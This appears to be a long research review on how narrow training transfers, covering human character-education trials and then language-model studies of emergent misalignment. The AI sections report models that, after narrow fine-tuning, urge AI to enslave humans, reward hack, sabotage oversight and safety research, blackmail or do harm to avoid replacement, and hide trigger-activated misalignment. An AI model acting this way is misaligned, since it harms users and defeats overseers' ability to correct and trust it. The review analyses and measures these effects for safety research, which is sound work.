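These are large differences for about 14 hours of lessons, and official records don't depend on what the men chose to tell researchers. But with 69 trained boys, the confidence interval for yearly earnings runs from a small loss to a gain of about C$12,000. Algan and colleagues estimate a return of $11 for every dollar spent, but that estimate depends heavily on earnings, so it is just as uncertain.

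The programme also involved more than the 14 hours. It cost about C$10,900 per boy in 2020 dollars, and staff also worked with parents and teachers. Algan and colleagues doubt that the work with parents and teachers mattered much, because the parents' behaviour did not change and only half the teachers agreed to take part.

### Mentors in Germany

Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, studied children aged about eight in Bonn and Cologne whose families had low incomes, less-educated parents or a single parent. They randomly offered 212 of 590 children a volunteer mentor, usually a university student, for up to a year, and about three-quarters of those offered a mentor got one. Each pair spent an afternoon a week cooking, visiting the zoo or talking, for about 92 hours in all.

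The researchers' measure of prosociality combined sharing (how many tokens exchangeable for toys a child gave to a child they didn't know), trust in people, and the mother's rating of how considerate the child was. Children who were offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the controls just after the programme and 0.22 higher two years later. The improvement was clearest in sharing and trust and not significant in the mothers' ratings. The interviewers didn't know who had been offered a mentor, and the mentors didn't know what the researchers would measure.

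The programme did not affect the children's patience or willingness to take risks. Kosse and colleagues point out that the mentors were much more prosocial than the children's mothers but hardly differed from them in patience or risk-taking. One would expect these results if the children were copying their mentors.

About four years after the programme, the same children had a chance to lie for money. Abeler, Falk and Kosse (2021), in *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty*, asked each child to predict a die roll silently, roll in private and say whether the prediction was right. A child who said yes received €2.50. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but only a sixth of predictions should come true by chance. If 65% of a group say yes, then

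share who lie = (0.65 − 0.167) ÷ 0.833 ≈ 58%

That was the estimate for the control group, compared with 44% for the children who had been offered a mentor. With 252 and 142 children in the two groups, the true difference could be from about 2 to 26 percentage points. This is still better evidence of lasting honesty than any from the oaths or moral stories, because the test came years later, at home, with no mentor present.

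Mentoring may also have affected schooling. ECONtribute's *Mentoring improves educational outcomes for socially disadvantaged children* reports that mentoring can narrow the gap between richer and poorer families in the choice of secondary school.

### Therapy and cash in Liberia

In *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (2023), Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues followed 999 men from Monrovia, Liberia, who were involved in crime and were 25 years old on average. The researchers randomly offered the men eight weeks of group cognitive behavioural therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. This therapy teaches people to notice harmful automatic thoughts and practise responding differently. Most of the counsellors were former fighters or criminals.

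Groups of 20 met three times a week for sessions of three or four hours, a total of 72 to 96 hours. The men practised controlling anger, planning ahead and presenting themselves as ordinary members of society. They had homework to do in real situations, and counsellors visited them at home or work on the days between sessions. The table shows the effects on an index of seven behaviours and attitudes, including theft, drug selling, fighting and carrying a weapon. Negative numbers are improvements.

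| Group | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Cash | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |

After ten years, men in the control group reported 1.8 thefts and robberies every two weeks, and men offered therapy, with or without cash, reported about one fewer. The overall effect was statistically significant for therapy with cash (p = 0.02) but not quite for therapy alone (p = 0.06).

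All of these results rely on what the men reported. To check their honesty, local researchers spent several days with 240 of them around the time of the one-year survey and judged whether each man stole, gambled, used marijuana or was homeless. On average, the men reported 1.12 of these four, and the researchers counted 1.21. Men who had been through therapy did not underreport significantly more than the others. The ten-year survey had no such check, but any wish to please the researchers would probably have weakened by then.

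Blattman and colleagues suggest that the cash helped because it gave the men time to practise their new habits. Most spent it on small businesses that failed within a year, so higher income can't explain the lasting effect. However, the ten-year difference between therapy with cash and therapy alone is only 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

### Fade-out

Many effects shrink once a programme ends. Blattman and colleagues describe Becoming a Man, a programme in Chicago schools that uses similar methods. In a trial with nearly 5,000 pupils, arrests fell by about half during the programme, but most of the benefit disappeared soon afterwards.

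An intervention's measured effect may shrink because people stop using what they learned or because the control group catches up. In Liberia, thefts and robberies by untreated men fell from 5.7 to 1.8 every two weeks within a year, so therapy had less crime to prevent.

The effect of therapy alone fell from 0.25 to 0.08 in a year, but was 0.20 after ten years. That looks odd if effects simply fade, and nearly all of the 30 researchers who made predictions expected the effect to be close to zero by then. It may have come back, but each estimate could easily be off by 0.1 through chance, so a steady effect of about 0.15 would also fit. So one disappointing follow-up is weak evidence that a benefit has gone.

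A skill can also fade after it has done some good. The Montreal boys' advantage in attention fell from 0.16 to 0.04 standard deviations by late adolescence. Around the same time, they began to do better at school than the controls. A boy who avoids repeating a grade at 12 keeps that benefit even if he later concentrates no better than the controls.

### Comparison with the programmes that failed

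| Programme | Contact time | Who took part | Practice outside the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness in British schools | Ten lessons | Ordinary classes | Very little |
| Positive Action | At least 35 hours a year | Whole schools | Some school-wide activities |
| Montreal | 14 hours, plus work with parents and teachers | The most disruptive boys | Tasks at home and school |
| German mentoring | About 92 hours | Children with fewer advantages | The meetings were part of everyday life |
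| Liberia | 72–96 hours, plus visits | Men involved in crime | Tasks in real situations |

Contact time doesn't explain the differences well. The Montreal boys had fewer hours of lessons in two years than Positive Action gives in one. Long and varied programmes can also fail. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study gave at-risk American boys tutoring, medical care and activities such as scouting, and follow-ups found that it had increased crime. Algan and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because the programme grouped troubled boys together, which the Montreal programme avoided.

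The choice of participants probably matters more. In Liberia, the quarter of men who were most violent and criminal at the start improved by 0.91 standard deviations with therapy alone, while the others hardly changed. Averaged over all the men, that is an effect of 0.23, about what the trial found. This supports Greenberg's objection to the federal trial of character programmes, that an average over all pupils can hide a benefit to a few. In Germany, the children who gained most were those whose mothers were less prosocial.

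The successful programmes also took place partly in the settings where people would need the new behaviour, and they brought new people into participants' lives. These explanations are plausible but hard to separate, because each programme combined several of them. Picking out three successes from a large field is also risky. The Liberian result is the least exposed to this risk, because the researchers registered in advance a single main outcome for the ten-year survey.

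### Far transfer or many near transfers?

Training many different skills can have broad effects without changing a general ability or character as a whole. Suppose that practising one skill also improves three closely related ones. Someone who spends 100 hours on a memory task would improve at four skills, while someone who divides the same hours among 25 different skills could improve at up to 100, even without any far transfer.

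If broad effects arise this way, they should have gaps wherever people had no relevant practice, and the results mostly show them. The Scots with more schooling had no special advantage in holding items in mind, and the Montreal boys became more trusting but not more altruistic. The Liberian men reported fewer thefts, but therapy made little difference to how they treated their partners. Some of these gaps may be small effects that the trials missed, and the measure of partner abuse was crude.

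The effects on earnings and marriage in Montreal may be closer to the training than they look. A man who stays calm when his manager criticises him is using much the same skill he practised at eight, when another boy bumped his desk. On Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, this transfer is far in time and place but near in content. If staying calm helps him keep his job, his higher income is a consequence of the skill rather than a further transfer of it.

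The German trial's effect on honesty is harder to explain this way, because the programme had no lessons on lying. The effect may be far transfer, with children becoming more considerate or trustworthy in general. But over 92 hours a child also sees a mentor keep promises, admit mistakes and play games fairly. Nobody recorded how often this happened, so we can't tell from the trial whether the children gained a general disposition or learned honesty from many small examples. A new trial could test this by giving two groups the same number of hours with a mentor, one doing many kinds of activity and the other only one kind. Both groups would later get a chance to cheat in a situation new to them.

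## What else changes when a language model is trained on one narrow task?

Researchers can train a language model in wrongdoing and then observe the rest of its behaviour, which they could not ethically do with people. Betley, Tan and colleagues found the best-known result by accident, while studying whether models can describe their own learned habits. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code, and when they asked it whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no. They published a full study, *Emergent Misalignment*, in February 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

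### Insecure code

The training data consisted of about 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for help with an ordinary program and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers removed comments and searched for words connected with security, so the text contained no statement that the code was dangerous.

According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. On a set of questions unrelated to code, it also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, up from 0%. In some answers it proposed that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, and in others it gave violent advice.

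According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, another copy of GPT-4o gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well it fitted human values and one for whether it made sense. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for making sense, and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values.

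The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the same researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% figure better shows how often an arbitrary question brings out the behaviour.

The effect doesn't depend on the later training that turns a model into a polite assistant. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had only been pretrained. When the model was labelled "Assistant" in the conversation, it gave misaligned answers 58% of the time after training on insecure code and 3% after secure code. When the label was "User_2", the rates were 6% and 2%. In these tests, the model had to fill in a template for a web page, a task that resembles the training more than an ordinary question does.

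### The classroom request

In the most informative control, the researchers kept the insecure code and changed only the request, so that the user gave a harmless reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not give an unusual number of misaligned answers in the standard tests. The code itself, including any sinister vocabulary in it, is therefore not enough to produce the effect.

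The researchers' explanation is that giving someone bad code implies malice if they trust you, but not if they asked for it. In the published reviews of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a referee suggested the simpler explanation that the classroom requests may act as a strong cue that ties the new behaviour to similar requests.

Later work partly supports the referee. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that giving a model an innocent reason for bad behaviour during training can leave misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, does give misaligned answers after the classroom training if the test questions include cues from the training requests. The harmless request still greatly reduces the spread of misalignment but doesn't fully prevent it.

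As another control, the researchers trained some models to comply with harmful requests. These models behaved very differently from the ones trained on insecure code, which rules out the idea that the insecure-code models had simply stopped refusing harmful requests.

### Bad advice and flawed tests

Training a model on wrong answers in many other subjects has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not have this effect. Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

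The table shows rates of misaligned answers from another team's experiments, which Betley and colleagues cite in their reply to the referees. Qwen3-32B is a smaller model that anyone can download.

| Trained on bad | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Security advice | 51% | 14% |

Schreiber and Goldstein say the same team found a rate of about 42% for Qwen3-32B after medical training. The two figures presumably come from different sets of questions, which is a reason not to read much into any single rate.

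Developers are more likely to reward cheating by mistake than to deliberately train a model on bad medical advice. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and an automatic grader rewards the good ones. If the grader only checks whether a program passes certain tests, the model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The evidence on how far this spreads is mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's article, reports that training a model to reward hack on real coding problems made it more deceptive. According to Betley and colleagues' reply to the referees, the training also led to more sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment,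 in which a model first read documents about reward hacks and then trained on tasks that allowed them. At about the time it learned to cheat, it also began trying to sabotage safety research. The timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other, but changing the training prompts in a similar way to the classroom request reduced the wider misalignment, which makes a causal link more likely.

### Harmless data

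Harmless training data can also have broad effects. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the reply gives a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. Afterwards, the model often responded as if it were still the nineteenth century. For example, it gave the number of American states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

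Training a language model on narrow data can change its behavior in unrelated contexts, an effect researchers call weird generalization. A model trained on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave more pro-Israel answers to political questions. Another model was trained on 90 personal facts that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. None of the facts was harmful or unique to him, but the model took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned.

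The same actor plays a killer robot in the first *Terminator* film and a protective one in the second. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on the protective robot's aims. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the killer robot's aims.

These experiments show that narrow training can have wide effects, and the researchers repeated some of them on other models. But the researchers chose the examples, so the results don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning has such effects. They can explain the effects afterwards but have no general theory for predicting them. Thorndike's theory also explained results afterwards but couldn't predict them.

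### Models that hardly change

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 downloadable models. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences to complete, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described the speaker tracking the person down with a gun.

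The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, most strongly on a test of deception, where the rate rose by 23 percentage points. Of the other 12 models, only two became significantly more misaligned in both training runs. Three did so in only one run, and seven in neither. The two models that became more misaligned in both runs were very large, with more than 200 billion weights each.

Model size probably matters less when the training data is something other than insecure code. According to Betley and colleagues' reply, another team found misalignment in models as small as half a billion weights after training them on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Insecure code may be a weak way to produce misalignment in small models.

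Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task, so they recommend stopping early. This is useful advice, but a small effect can exist even when the result isn't significant, and in two of the seven cases stopping early meant giving up part of the task, 13% in one and 25% in the other. "Overtrained" is also a slightly odd description, since the misalignment appears during one pass through the data. Betley and colleagues found that further passes didn't increase it.

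### Eight kinds of misbehaviour

Most studies report a single percentage of misaligned answers, which depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off score. Some answers counted as misaligned may reflect incompetence rather than malice, because fine-tuning can damage a model enough that it gives dangerous advice by mistake.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark meant to fix these problems. The researchers fine-tuned eight downloadable models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours: abuse, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, making things up, and flattery. For each model, they left out test items on the same subject as the fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control copy on the same questions with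 good answers. The control copies hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the effect, not the questions or the fine-tuning itself.

The measure is the increase in a behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

For example, if a model deceives in 60% of cases before training and 77% afterwards, the shift is 0.17 ÷ 0.40 = 0.425. The table shows the average shifts for six of the models and the changes in their scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

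| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Flattery | Ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.22 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | +0.2 |

Models differed enormously in how much they changed, and the amount of change didn't follow model size. Ministral-3-14B changed most, but it also lost the most ability, which may account for part of its score. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed at all. This may not mean that its values are more stable, because it has an unusual design and the fine-tuning method left an important part of most of its layers untouched.

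The older eight-question test is a reasonable guide to the overall amount of change, with a correlation of 0.84, but a much worse guide to which behaviours changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code, averaged over the eight models, gave a score of zero on the older test but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

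The controls make this the best evidence on how unevenly the effects of narrow training spread. However, the researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so some differences may be due to chance. They also measured shifts only in coherent answers, and incoherent answers became more common in every model, by 26 percentage points in Qwen3-8B.

### Where the variation comes from

Two studies from 2026 look for the causes of this unevenness, one mainly in the training data and the other partly in the model before fine-tuning. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the subject of a request from the kind of task. They wrote harmful answers on medicine, finance and sport, with advice, tutoring, criticism and summarising tasks for each subject. They then trained a model on one of the 12 combinations of subject and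 task at a time and tested it on all of them.

Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another but less easily between tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine also tutored badly in finance, while a change from tutoring to another task usually reduced the effect. Advice and tutoring were an exception and affected each other strongly, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. The same pattern appeared in an artificial language in which the researchers controlled how similar the tasks and subjects were. Transfer here depends on what two tasks share, as Thorndike expected, but sharing a subject matters less than sharing a type of task. Some questions also leave more room for harm than others, since it is easier to give harmful investment advice than to write a harmful summary of a page of mathematics.

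Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether they could predict which questions would draw harmful answers after fine-tuning. On large sets of questions, the fine-tuned and pretrained models' harmlessness scores for each question correlated at about 0.30, so the pretrained model's answers account for roughly 9% of the variation. The model's internal activity as it read a question, measured before any narrow fine-tuning, predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation. The influence is partial, and the evidence is correlational and comes from a few models in one family.

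Zhang and colleagues also trained models on answers from a chemistry forum. The most unpopular answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones. But even the most popular answers caused some, so good data in one subject evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

### Recovery

For character education to work, good behaviour has to spread too. The simplest test is whether good training can repair a misaligned model. When OpenAI took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code, its rate of misaligned answers returned to 0% after 120 examples. Askin and colleagues likewise found that training on good answers for almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it.

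This is good evidence that the damage measured by standard tests is easy to reverse, but weak evidence that training can create a new disposition. The model had behaved well before the harmful training, so a few examples may only have restored its earlier behavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also warns that light retraining may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* reports that later training on good conversations, or mixing good examples with the bad ones, can still leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Qureshi gives an example of mixing in a summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers. A model trained on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal recipes generally behaved well. It became misaligned when a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context, so a test that never mentioned the sea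 would have missed the problem.

### Good conduct in one subject

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI ran the closest counterpart to a character education trial. They wrote realistic conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness, fairness, caution and openness to correction, and used reinforcement learning to reward replies that showed those traits. In one experiment, these conversations were all about health and replaced only 5% of the model's ordinary training data. A comparison model had the same amount of training without these conversations.

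The researchers then gave both models 19 tests outside health. The health-trained model did better on 17 of them, by an average of 11 percentage points, and 14 of these improvements were significant. It did significantly worse on one test. The table shows four of the results, where higher scores mean better behaviour.

| Test | Ordinary training | With health conversations | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
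| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.14 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.60 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Questions about alignment | 0.94 | 0.98 | Yes |
| General misalignment | 0.84 | 0.88 | No |

Other experiments, with conversations on 12 subjects, help to explain the result. Rewarding the traits improved scores on seven of ten representative tests, but when the researchers used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead, no scores improved significantly. This works like a strict active control, since only the reward differed.

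The trained model also refused more requests. Refusals rose from 13% to 24% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. When the researchers compared only cases that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

A model might also behave well because it recognises a test, as pupils may with a questionnaire on honesty. To check this, the researchers looked at 16 tests based on real users' conversations. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 over all 53 tests. Some of the improvement may appear only in artificial situations, or these tests may have left less room for improvement.

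This is fairly strong evidence that rewarding good conduct in one subject can improve conduct in others. The transfer is far in subject but nearer in content, because the training rewarded honesty in health conversations and many of the other tests measured honesty. Schools hope for this kind of transfer when they teach honesty through stories. The main weakness is that the comparison includes only one trained model of each kind, so nobody knows how much the result would vary if the company repeated the training.

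Good conduct in models is not a single trait, however. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of about 0.11, lower than the 0.23 that Hartshorne and May found between different kinds of cheating in children. A weak correlation doesn't rule out transfer from training, but it is a reason to test many kinds of behaviour separately.

### Explained principles

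Some developers now teach models reasons as well as examples. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training. Claude uses it to write practice conversations and to rank possible replies. This description doesn't show that the method works, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

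In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different data. A token in the table is a word or part of a word.

| Added training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations (30 million tokens) | 15% |
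| The same, with fuller ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Such advice without a final rewriting | 19% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of resisting temptation had little effect, even though the situations closely resembled the test. Examples that also explained the choice worked much better. Training the model to give advice is the most interesting case for transfer, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to discuss it. This training also gave the best results on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, whereas practice on situations like the test did not carry over well.

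The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons. In the final rewriting, Claude revised each reply to fit the constitution, which could have improved the replies' tone, judgement and accuracy as well as their explanations. Anthropic also designed the training and the tests. Still, the drop from 22% to about 1% is large. Quite different material also helped in another experiment, where documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

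In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated learning a principle from practising it. They trained models on documents explaining how an AI should behave and why, then on short conversations that showed the behaviour. In the test, the model was in charge of a company's email, found out there that it might be replaced, and had a chance to do harm to prevent this.

Training on both the documents and the example conversations cut misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in one downloadable model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on only one of them reduced it far less. The combination pairs a principle with practice, as in Judd's experiment, where boys learned about refraction before throwing darts at an underwater target. The researchers repeated the training four times for each condition, which makes this result more reliable than most. The advantage of adding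 the documents may not last with much more training, though. With enough example conversations that included written reasoning, misaligned behaviour in one of the models approached zero without the documents.

A smaller experiment shows that the reason given for a model's preferences can affect how they transfer to other subjects. Li and colleagues first trained one model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both on identical statements of those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The model trained on the affordability documents favoured cheaper art and transport, and the other took more pro-American political positions.

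The same study also compared five bare rules with the same rules plus either explanations or many detailed sub-rules. Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour. Models twisted rules to justify harm less often with explanations than with sub-rules. In one model, the rate fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. In the other, it fell from 6% to 2% with sub-rules and 0% with explanations. The evidence for adding either kind of guidance is therefore stronger than the evidence for choosing explanations over sub-rules.

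## Do language models carry skills further than people do?

Emergent misalignment is a change in a model's tendencies, but most of the research on people concerns their abilities. It would be fairer to compare that research with studies of whether training a model in one skill improves its other skills. Such training often does, but the gains are uneven, and some of them may come from learning how to answer a test.

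### From mathematics to law

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied 18 downloadable models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that developers had trained with reinforcement learning, mostly in mathematics or programming. It used 16 tests of mathematics, programming and less structured subjects such as law, medicine and finance to compare each model with the version from before that training.

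Models trained only in mathematics gained an average of 2.2 percentage points in mathematics and 4.8 in programming. Models trained only in programming gained 9.5 points in programming and 15.4 in mathematics. But across all models trained in either or both, scores in the less structured subjects fell by 0.3 points.

Oddly, both groups gained more in the subject they had not practised. These averages come from a few models whose results varied widely. One programming model gained 30 points in the subject it had practised and lost 23 in the other, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 in both. Eight of the 18 models got worse at the subject they had practised.

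Some of the changes may have little to do with reasoning. The answers on one medical test are yes, no or maybe, so guessing should score about 33%. One model scored 3.3% on it before being trained in finance and 1.3% afterwards, presumably because the grader could not read most of its answers.

Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, training three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and improved at programming, but its average score outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points. A Llama model given the same mathematics training gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, so their conclusion that gains don't reach unfamiliar subjects is slightly too strong.

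They suggest that mathematics and programming share strict, step-by-step reasoning that law and medicine lack. This resembles Thorndike's theory, but it doesn't explain why the third copy, trained on the less structured subjects, got worse at those subjects and improved at mathematics.

### Which subjects benefit

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-4B, each on 5,000 problems from one subject. The logic problems are about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

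| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic puzzles raised the model's mathematics scores 94% as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics raised its logic scores only 12% as much as training on the puzzles did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's pretraining included a lot of mathematics but few such puzzles. If so, almost any practice could bring out its mathematical skill, but it had to learn to solve the puzzles by training on them.

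The model had only been pretrained, so it may also have had to learn how to give an answer at all. Guessing should score 25% on the science questions, which have four options. The model scored about 10% before the mathematics training and only 19.6% after it, so the gain of 9 points is poor evidence of better scientific reasoning.

### The same training in different models

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The table shows some of the models' scores before and after training.

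| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Competition programming | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Questions about a passage | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

On three of the four tests outside mathematics, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. The models also differed before fine-tuning, since only Gemma had already been trained as an assistant.

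Cheng and colleagues think the training mostly changes how often a model uses methods it already has. They had Qwen answer each of 240 questions 16 times before training and 16 times after. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. On one programming question, 8 of the 16 answers used a technique called binary search before training, and all 16 did afterward.

Suppose a model chooses among three methods on a new problem, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and its mathematics training favoured the first two. In Cheng and colleagues' simplified theory, the third method disappears and the others keep their proportions:

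chance of the first method = 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.30) = 62.5%

The model's success rate rises from 50% to 62.5% if only the first method works on this problem, but falls from 20% to zero if only the third works. The same training can therefore help with one task and hurt another. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in the 16 earlier answers to that question. These methods may be new, but a rare method can easily be absent from a sample of 16.

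Most experiments on emergent misalignment train a model to imitate examples, so imitation is the closer comparison. When Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma to imitate 40,000 worked mathematics solutions, its score in competition programming fell from 24.4% to 6.9%, and its score in following instructions from 69.3% to 23.9%. Its scores on two other tests fell to zero, though one of those tests cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, so the model may have failed it partly because its answers were too long. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that imitating mathematics solutions damages other skills more than reinforcement learning does, and that even reinforcement learning brings only limited gains outside mathematics. Narrow imitation can therefore affect a wide range of skills too, but it makes many of them worse.

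### Larger models

Narrow training has also improved distant skills in a larger model. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office tasks involving tools such as spreadsheets, calendars and web browsers, but no software engineering. The model's success rate on a test of making changes to real software projects then rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. That is about 42 more tasks out of 731, which is hard to attribute to luck with particular tasks. On a second software test, the rate rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, a gain of only two or three tasks.

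The model also checked its work more often, including a formal test in 73% of its attempts at the software projects, up from 37%. Checking is useful for both spreadsheets and programs, so this transfer is far in subject but closer in procedure. It is also partly a change of disposition, since the model could already run tests.

However, Mehta and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a different model, Kimi K2.6, and then used reinforcement learning. They did not test the two stages separately, so part of the benefit may come from copying Kimi's way of working. They also ran this training only once, and they work for Surge AI, which supplies training data.

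The same company trained an even larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, by reinforcement learning alone. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) report in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that training it on 1,700 programming tasks raised its scores on six other programming tests by 5 to 20 points. This is nearer transfer, because all the tests involve programming. Before training, the model's typical failed attempt on one of the tests already passed 86% of the checks on the new feature, so a small improvement could turn many failures into successes.

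Gains in such experiments tend to shrink as the test becomes less like the training. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), training on computer-generated decision problems raised scores by 0.63 on new kinds of optimisation problem, but by only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of problems that changed the structure of the decision or limited how far the model could explore. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), practice at using software tools added 7.8 and 9.8 points on two other tests of tool use, while scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed level or rose modestly.

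### Levers and a door

Gick and Holyoak gave people a solved problem and checked whether they used the solution elsewhere. In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models, using a virtual room with seven levers and a locked door. In each attempt, the player pushes two levers and tries the door. The player has 30 attempts to find three combinations that work. In some rooms, one lever releases three others, any of which unlocks the door. In the rest, any of three levers releases the same final lever, which unlocks the door.

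The test of transfer is a new room with the same structure but rearranged levers. The results for people come from a 2018 experiment. The table shows the average number of attempts needed.

| | No earlier room | After a similar room | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | Yes |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | Yes |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.74 | 12.92 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | No |
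| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | No |

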